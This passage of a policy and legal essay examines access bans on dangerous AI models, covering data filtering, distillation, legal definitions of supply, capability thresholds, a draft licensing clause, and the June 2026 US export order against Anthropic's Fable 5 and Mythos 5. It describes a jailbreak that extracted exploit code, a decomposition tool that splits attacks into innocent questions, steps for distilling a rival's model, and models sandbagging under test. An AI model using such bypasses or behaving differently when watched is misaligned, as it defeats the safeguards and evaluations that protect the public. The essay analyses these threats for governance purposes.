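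OpenAI had less success with a milder version of this approach. It roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. A likely reason is that a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset. Casper and colleagues conclude only that the success of filtering may depend on the details.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the gap in knowledge harder to fill. They filtered medical text, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, out of the training data. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, it took 0.10 million tokens after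 filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined method, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model, it took only three times as many, so the combined method seems to work better as models grow.

Two million tokens is still only about a million and a half words, which a determined adversary could easily collect on most subjects. On medical exam questions, longer retraining also eliminated the method's lead over a finer kind of filtering. The figures are not directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different subjects and tests of recovery. This problem is common in the field because earlier studies each chose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to address it by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models.

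Developers of biological AI already filter training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it on the excluded genomes. Nobody knows how much difference the filter had made, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

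Filtering suits biology because much of the danger lies in specialised facts that most users never need. It suits Heron much less well, because a filter that removed enough programming to prevent Heron's attacks would probably ruin the product. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems.

For biology, a company could supply two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models offer a filtered version to the public and reserve the full one for trusted users. If the company released only the filtered version for download, users would get a model that lacked some abilities, and a regulator could ask how much retraining it had withstood without regaining them and who had tested this.

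### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access has a leak of its own, called distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Companies do this with their own models all the time, to make small, cheap versions of large ones. A rival can do it to Heron without permission:

1. The rival opens accounts and sends Heron a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It saves Heron's answers.
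3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers to the same tasks.
4. It tests the new model on fresh problems and goes back to Heron for more examples where the model is weak.

The rival ends up with a model that has some of Heron's abilities, without ever receiving Heron's weights. It holds its own model's weights outright and can publish them. The company can close the rival's accounts, which prevents further copying but does not recover the answers already saved. Shevlane called this model stealing and suggested limiting the number of queries from each user, but a rival with many accounts can get round such limits.

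In 2026 American laboratories accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. Critics replied that the laboratories had built their own models from other people's writing, often without asking. That is a fair point about who deserves sympathy, but the security problem would exist even if the laboratories had paid for all of that writing. A better objection is that a large number of queries does not prove that the competitors' models gained much ability. Measuring the gain would require retraining a competitor's model without the copied answers and comparing the results, which outsiders cannot do.

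If safeguards stop Heron from writing attacks, the rival gets no examples of attacks to train on, but it can still copy Heron's programming skill and develop the ability to write attacks from there. Distillation can also help a cautious developer. O'Brien and colleagues cite a small proof of concept in which researchers distilled models on filtered data to avoid passing on an unwanted ability. Those models had at most 500 million weights, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Heron.

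### When possession changes hands

Anyone who receives a model's weights possesses the model. Open release gives the weights to everyone who downloads the file, and private transfer gives them to one recipient, who may pass them on. An access ban that allowed private transfers would let the company create new holders of Heron by contract, each with its own staff to trust and its own computers to protect. A recipient's promise to be careful lowers the risk, but the recipient still has the weights.

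A company that offers hosted access keeps possession of the model, even when the safeguards are off and a customer could cause a disaster before anyone intervenes. With fine-tuning access, the company also keeps the weights, but the customer takes over part of the company's control. It makes sense to treat each fine-tuned version as a new model that the company must test before supplying.

Distillation is the difficult case because someone can build a partial copy of a model from many individually harmless answers. Treating every answer as a transfer would ban hosting altogether. Requiring the hosting company to look for copying and stop it would be more practical, even though some rivals would still succeed.

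## Defining the forbidden act and the covered capability

An access ban has to specify which acts count as supply and which systems are too dangerous to supply. Legislators have already defined supply several times, mostly for laws with broader aims. Their definitions differ most on whether a company "deploys" a model when only its own staff use it.

### What counts as supply

The European Union's AI Act takes its vocabulary from product safety law. *Article 3* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or general-purpose model in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time with a given system or model. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either directly to its operator or for the supplier's own use.

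The company's free release of Heron in September would count, because it is part of a business. A hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may fall outside the definition. Whether internal use counts depends on what the company has built. The wording on own use applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. The April tests would therefore not count, but if the company then built Heron into a tool for its own staff, it would be putting a system into service.

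A public authority can be a system's operator, so supplying Heron to a ministry also counts, although the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The definitions do not mention corporate groups. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so giving it a Heron tool for its own work looks like supply for first use, but a company could argue that nothing has reached a market.

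From 2 December 2026 the Act will also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Nearly all the Act's older prohibitions forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Article 1, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists the same three acts separately. A ban in this form combines an access ban with a use ban, so it would cover both the seller and the buyer of an app that undresses people in photographs. The seller could not avoid the ban by giving the app away, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

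China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are narrower. Article 2 covers those who use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Internal use is therefore outside the measures, and on a natural reading so is supply to a subsidiary or a ministry whose staff are the only users. *Beyond the Binary* describes the measures as applying to open and closed models alike. That is right for a firm that runs a public chatbot on an open model, but less clear for a developer that only uploads weights, because the developer may not be providing a service.

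California's legislature came closer to an access ban in 2024. Under AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not make a very large model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same limit applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that an earlier draft left in-house use unclear.

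Free release would have counted under SB 1047 because public use is foreseeable. Supply to a subsidiary that sells products would probably have counted as commercial. A contract with an intelligence agency is harder to classify, because the sale is commercial but the use is neither commercial nor public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to a California State Assembly summary.

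New York passed a similar ban and then dropped it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

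The New York State Legislature's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the ban. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper calls the dropped duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. For internal use, large developers only have to send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The California Legislature's digest of its later law, SB 53, describes a similar arrangement.

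The final Act retains a limited form of the ban by requiring a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that has promised not to release models above some level of danger would break the law by releasing one. But it could promise less from the start, or weaken the promise later and publish its reasons within thirty days.

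| Law | Free release of weights | Own internal use | Supply to a subsidiary | Supply to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if part of a commercial activity | Yes, for a finished system | Probably | Yes, unless exclusively for military or security purposes |
| China's 2023 measures | Unclear if the developer offers no service | No | No, unless the subsidiary serves the public | No, unless the government body serves the public |
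| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes, beyond training and evaluation | Probably, if the use is commercial | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Yes | Yes, with similar exceptions | Yes, as use or as supply | Yes |
| RAISE Act, final version | Yes | No, only reporting duties | Unclear | Yes, but risk from lawful federal activity does not count |

For an access ban, New York's final definition is the best starting point because it covers only what leaves the company. A definition that included the company's own use would also cover staff who use Heron to attack a rival, but the company would then have to consider whether it was breaking the law every time it used Heron to find holes in a utility's software. The definition also needs a sentence on whether subsidiaries count as third parties. The final RAISE Act leaves this open because it defines "affiliate" only to add up a group's revenue.

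### Where to set the capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated test result or level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. The American statutes mostly use computing power instead. Both versions of the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the 2025 version also required a computing cost above $100 million. The 2025 version separately covered models distilled from such a model if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The final version dropped this distillation provision, which would have covered some of the copying described earlier.

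A size threshold can miss small models that cause great harm. NTIA noted in 2024 that people were making child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate imagery with open models far smaller than the 10 billion weights in its definition of a dual-use model.

The European Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a poor threshold for an access ban because it rises as the best models improve. If Heron is among the best models in 2026 and average in 2029, it will have dropped out of the category while still being able to shut off a city's water.

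The companies' own frameworks deal with danger more directly. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. In cybersecurity, High covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

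Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do much more damage.

Heron would be at least High under OpenAI's cyber definition. Whether it is Critical depends on how many other systems it can break into. A court would also have to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, which each company now decides for its own product. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic, which in 2025 flagged a potentially high weapons risk in its closed model Opus 4, with DeepSeek, whose open R1 model outscored Opus 4 on a general index that July. The contrast is only suggestive, because a general index does not measure help with weapons.

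One way to put a number on "meaningful" is an uplift study, which compares people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The Future Society reports that experts at a closed session it organised in December 2025 proposed such studies for measuring manipulation, but the method also suits Heron. A regulator could give 100 competent programmers a replica of the water plant's network and let half of them use Heron. If two of the 50 without Heron break in and six of the 50 with it do, the success rate rises from 4% to 12%, which is eight percentage points or a threefold increase. A law that forbids doubling an attacker's chances would cover Heron, but one that allows an increase of up to ten percentage points would not. With groups this small, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

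Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary because abilities improve gradually. Participants at the session complained about this when discussing AI systems that improve other AI systems. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but drivers still know how fast they may drive.

### Danger added to what is already public

An uplift study's result also depends on what the people without Heron are allowed to use. A model's absolute danger is the harm someone could do with it. Its added danger is how much more harm they could do with it than with the sources they already have. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's description of a nerve agent has some absolute danger but almost no added danger.

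California's SB 1047 and New York's final Act both exclude harm from public information, but they differ on which sources count as public. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources "other than a covered model" or its derivatives, so an AI model below the bill's size limit counted as a public source. New York's Act counts only sources "other than a foundation model", which rules out most general AI models.

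The choice of baseline matters because small additions accumulate. Suppose novices succeed at some dangerous task 10% of the time with books and a search engine, and each new open model raises this by five points. Suppose also that a law forbids any release that adds more than ten points to what is already public. If earlier models count as public, every release is lawful, and after eight of them novices succeed half the time. If the baseline remains books and search engines, the third release is illegal. OpenAI's framework also uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

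A fixed baseline can bar a company from publishing a model even when anyone can already download an equally dangerous one, which hurts the company without protecting anyone. A regulator could exempt models that add nothing measurable to an existing open model. But developers would then try to persuade the regulator that every small improvement was too small to measure.

Exclusions for public information fit biology better than hacking. A pump controller's weaknesses may be listed in a public database, but most people still could not exploit them, and Heron could do it for them. New York's exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it would not apply if Heron carried out an attack. But the Act counts a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that a criminal closely directs might not count. California's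 bill was wider, covering both models that conduct attacks on critical infrastructure and models that provide precise instructions for them.

### Judging the system as supplied

The main advantage claimed for access bans is that a regulator can judge the system customers receive, including its safeguards, whereas a possession ban must account for every capability latent in the weights. An access ban can therefore permit the supply of Heron with safeguards and prohibit its supply without them, although the weights are identical.

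Legislators have already used this idea in SB 1047, which required developers to test for unreasonable risk with a procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate". Some of the red lines that The Future Society collected have the same form. One would require that publicly deployed systems be unable to generate child sexual abuse material, which a developer could achieve with filters even if the underlying model could generate it. Another would bar the public release of any system that can shift beliefs on a scale that threatens people's autonomy.

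This makes the tester's job more manageable. Instead of looking for every ability in the weights, the tester has to find out whether a customer with an ordinary account can get Heron to attack a utility. The answer depends heavily on how many times the customer may try. Take the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of about a 50% success rate with ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, then:

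1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. If the company closed the account after three attempts, the figure would be about 19%. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the true figures would probably be higher. Account limits can matter as much as the model's refusals, and a test of the weights alone would not measure their effect.

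The approach still has three weaknesses.

Testers can miss things, and a failed attempt to break Heron is no stronger evidence of safety under an access ban. The ban does make a mistake less harmful when access is hosted, because the company can add a filter or suspend the service once someone finds the weakness. For this reason, participants in The Future Society's session wanted continuous monitoring after release as well as tests before it, although they were discussing manipulation and child safety. The EU definitions similarly assume that a provider can recall a system by getting it back or disabling it, but a provider cannot do either with downloaded weights.

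A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It might perform below its ability, which is known as sandbagging, or refuse requests that it would accept from customers. According to The Future Society, researchers have already seen models act differently under observation. This is a particular problem for judging the system as supplied, because the regulator is relying partly on the model's refusals. Outside filters are more dependable here because they work whether or not the model refuses. Testers can also train a copy to perform as well as it can, and compare test results with records of real use. New York's final Act requires developers to report some deception by a model to the state within 72 hours, if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

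Finally, a model can gain abilities after release. A customer might connect Heron to a scanning program, give it more computing time, or combine it with another model that plans attacks. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to describe how they tested for modification, extra computing power and combination with other software. SB 1047 also required tests for changes after training, including access to new tools. But a developer can test Heron only with programs that already exist. The final RAISE Act requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. An outsider's new tool does not trigger this requirement, because the developer has not changed the model.

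### Open release with the safeguards off

When the company publishes Heron's weights, it also supplies every version that recipients can easily make, including those without refusals. Testing Heron with its safeguards on therefore shows very little about what recipients will have. The regulator has to judge the model with its safeguards off, ideally after testers have deliberately trained it for harm, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

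SB 1047 took this approach. Its ban applied to "covered model derivatives", which included copies with the safeguards removed and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to account for other people's fine-tuning until it used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost $10 million. At that point, the result became a new covered model with its own developer. The computation threshold was 30% of what was needed to train the smallest model under the bill, so the original developer had to allow for a very well-equipped adversary.

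For open release, an access ban loses most of its main advantage over a possession ban, because it too has to deal with the latent abilities that make a possession ban so hard to define. It still has a smaller advantage, since only developers who want to publish a model need to pass the test, and a company that fails can keep the model and offer guarded access instead.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes to organise this choice in tiers. Most models could stay freely downloadable. For models above a defined safety threshold that have clear scientific value, developers would offer only the researcher downloads and closed test environments described earlier. Models too dangerous even for those would not be released. Developers would bear the burden of showing safety but would not have to withdraw existing models.

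The proposal leaves the thresholds mainly to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and gives an example of how hard they would be to set. In 2025 the US National Academies and RAND, a research organisation, both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help. But the Academies, which concentrated on specialised design tools, recommended less urgency than RAND, which studied general language models. The tier for a biology model could therefore depend on which experts a government consulted. Without set thresholds, the proposal is a sensible outline but not yet a rule that a company could obey or break.

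NTIA considered staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while studying the effects. This would help most with dangers that show up in hosted use. But if the last stage is open release, that stage is still irreversible.

A ban on publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, since courts have protected some open-source software. NTIA also cited an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who states in its title that there is no general right to distribute weights. Lawmakers would reduce the risk by forbidding people to hand over a working model but letting them publish research about it.

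### A model clause

The following clause puts these choices together:

> 1. No person may supply a covered system to another person without a licence.
> 2. "Supply" means publishing or handing over the weights, running the system at another person's request, or training it further for them, with or without payment. Companies in the same group are separate persons. A government body is a person.
> 3. A system is "covered" if, in the form available to the recipient, it would give someone materially more help than sources other than AI models would in killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or in causing more than a billion dollars of damage. If the recipient gets the weights, that form includes any version a skilled recipient could make for $10 million or less.
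> 4. A supplier breaks this rule if it knew that the system was covered, or would have known had it tested with reasonable care and responded to later evidence.
> 5. This rule does not apply to supply to an approved tester on the supplier's own servers. Nobody breaks this rule merely by receiving a system.

The harm figures come from New York's final Act, and the $10 million figure comes from California's bill. Running the system "at another person's request" covers hosted access, so nobody has to argue about who controls the weights, as NATO and its critics argue about who controls bombs. The fourth paragraph removes the incentive to cancel the April tests. The company's own use of Heron remains lawful.

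Governments will dislike being treated as ordinary recipients. A defence ministry could still get Heron under a licence, but the licensing authority would often belong to the same government. Exempting governments altogether would make the clause simpler, but foreign intelligence services would then be free to buy.

#### The subsidiary that tests utilities

The company sets up a wholly owned security firm and gives the firm's staff unguarded hosted access to Heron. Under the clause, this is supply of a covered system to another person, so the company needs a licence. New York's final Act does not settle this point.

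A utility then hires the firm to test its network and receives a report on the weaknesses. This is also supply, because the firm has run Heron at another person's request. But the utility gets only a report on its own pumps and cannot direct Heron at anyone else's. Heron is probably not covered when supplied this way, though the report could help an attacker who stole it. The firm would need a licence if it let the utility's engineers send requests to unguarded Heron themselves.

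#### The student who puts Heron back online

In October the company takes Heron's weights down, and a student who downloaded them uploads a copy to another site. The clause applies to the student because it covers anyone who supplies a system, whether or not they built it. New York's final Act would not apply, because the student did not train Heron. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers.

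Whether the student has broken the rule depends on what he knew. If the regulator had already announced that Heron was covered, he knew or should have known. Before an announcement, nobody could reasonably expect a student to run a $10 million test. The hosting site, too, may not know what it is hosting until somebody tells it. A public list of covered models would settle most such cases, but criminals could also use it to learn which files to look for.

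#### The program that someone else writes

Heron passes careful tests in June, and the company opens hosted access with safeguards. In August an outside programmer publishes a free tool that splits an attack on a water utility into dozens of innocent-looking questions, sends them to Heron and assembles the answers. The company has changed nothing, but its customers can now do something they could not do in June.

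The company did not break the rule in June or July, because reasonable tests would not have revealed the danger. Once it learns of the tool, or should have learned of it, every further answer is a new act of supply. It must then block the tool, change the safeguards or suspend the service. If it had instead published the weights in June after equally careful tests, it would not have supplied anything new in August, so the regulator would have no supply to stop under the clause.

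## The US order of June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, American officials faced a real version of the problem Heron had in August. Anthropic had opened hosted access to a powerful model, and within three days officials heard of a way around its safeguards. Congress had not passed an access ban, so officials used export law to the same effect for 18 days.

### One model, two products

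Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable was the public version, with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

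Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, helped attack these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The company expected that somebody eventually would find one.

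At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the company now needed an individual export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed online.

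### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyberweapon. In July a congressional committee questioned Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export bureau. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. S&P Global reported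 his testimony that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, does such assessments.

Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

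Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. Its comparison is still good evidence that the particular findings in Amazon's report added little danger, but weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could have obtained by the same method. Sacks's description is far more alarming, but he offered much less to support it.

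The comparison also includes other AI models in its baseline, which the model clause in the previous section rules out. Anthropic would still have a good defence under that clause, because a few minor flaws fall far short of fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The government's political dispute with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

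### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

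Mythos 5, the more dangerous product, went first to named American defenders, while Fable 5, which had safeguards, went to everybody. When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with the government about them. Treating the two products differently was more sensible than the original order, which had treated them alike.

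To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, and those requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those promises, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. A company in that position has strong reasons to do as officials ask, whether or not the officials could win in court.

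Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Software engineers have a common scale for ordinary security flaws, but in June neither companies nor officials had one for jailbreaks. The draft scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic something more definite to argue about. But it counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so the same jailbreak would score lower each year as those models improved.

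### Is an answer an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under a 2018 statute. For example, a company may need a licence to send a chip design abroad if the rules control it.

The company may also need one to show the design to a foreign engineer in its California office. The law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which roughly means that the foreigner sees or learns what the law protects.

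BIS can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because BIS has informed the company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published Anthropic's letter on 16 June, and the legal grounds in it were strange. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Commerce also cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technology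 essential to national security. That power fits the order better, but it does not settle whether someone who sends Fable a prompt and reads the answer has received an export.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

Export controls most easily cover the weights, because a foreign employee who works directly with them probably receives a deemed export. But Fable's customers never get the weights, so a control on weights alone would have shut out some of Anthropic's staff and left Fable available to the public. Rozenshtein noted that those staff might include researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

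Access is the hardest case. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing something briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable customer sends text and gets text back without seeing any weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release. If the exchange is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users inside the United States.

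Commerce could answer that a customer can extract part of a model by distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay replies by comparing this to reconstructing source code, the readable text that programmers write, from object code, the translation that computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can partly do this, but the deemed-export rule still leaves out object code. By the same reasoning, hosted access should not count as a release just because a customer could laboriously copy part of the model.

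If anything, the analogy overstates Commerce's case, because someone with object code has a working program, while a Fable customer has only a collection of answers. Distillation may be a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't change what "release" means in the current rules.

A model's answers may themselves be controlled, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, whoever or whatever wrote it. If a foreign customer persuades Heron to write out the design of a controlled radar part, the customer has certainly received that answer.

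This could already be happening. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions. Each model gave information on at least one category of weapon that would probably fall under the separate export rules for arms. The testers did not check the answers by building anything. The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, and that a customer's trickery would not automatically excuse the company, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault.

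But this theory supports controlling particular answers rather than a whole model. Commerce's letter named the two models but no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, so he had to guess at its contents. He too doubted that remote use alone is an export, and he thought a blanket ban would need proof that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. His view is therefore closer to the essay's than his word "plausible" suggests. Now that the letter is public, the essay's doubts look stronger.

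The government's wider powers under other laws do not fit well either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### Published weights

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software, which broadly means material available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it. The reasoning is that requiring a license for something everybody can already get is futile and hinders research and debate.

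The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion, which seems optimistic because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but had not published its code or weights. Fable's answers would not obviously qualify either, since a model generates each one for a particular user, as Just Security's article notes.

The exclusion suits open release much better, with a very odd result:

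| What happens | Does the recipient get the weights? | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Canada sends Fable a prompt | No | Commerce required a licence from 12 to 30 June, on disputed authority |
| A foreign employee works with Fable's weights in California | Yes | Probably a deemed export |
| Anthropic sends the weights privately to a foreign company | Yes | An export, which needed a licence under the June letter |
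| A foreigner downloads another developer's published weights | Yes | Outside the rules if the weights count as published |

This is nearly backwards, given what each recipient gains. The Canadian needed a licence to get only guarded answers, while a person who downloads a whole model needs none. The rule also favours developers that restrict copying less. One that lets anyone copy its weights clearly qualifies, but one whose licence limits copying might not.

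A letter might still bind a company that received it before publishing its weights, because unpublished weights are ordinary technology. But Commerce would have to know about the release in advance, since a letter sent after the weights were online would be too late.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of certain closed models to the export control list as ECCN 4E091. Published weights were exempt. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying it had stifled American innovation. The entry would have given Commerce a firmer basis for controlling Fable's weights in 2026, but a customer's prompt would still not have counted as an export.

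Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only "at the right chokepoints". The clearest chokepoint is chips. Chip controls cannot take back a downloaded file, but they can limit the number of copies run and the amount of further training. They do little about a model small enough to run on ordinary machines.

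### The lawsuit and the customers

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Part of its development team worked in Canada and had lost access to Fable. Legion called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and asked the court to set aside the order. Anthropic was not a party. Legion argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

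Legion dropped its claims soon after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether hosted access is an export, and Commerce can argue again that it is. Legion's chief executive had already raised this concern, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

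OpenAI faced something similar, though without a licence order. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Congress could settle the legal question by changing the law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules do not cover remote use. Even if the bill became law, someone would still have to decide which models count as controlled.

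Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The company repeated the call on 12 June and objected that the order had not followed such a process.

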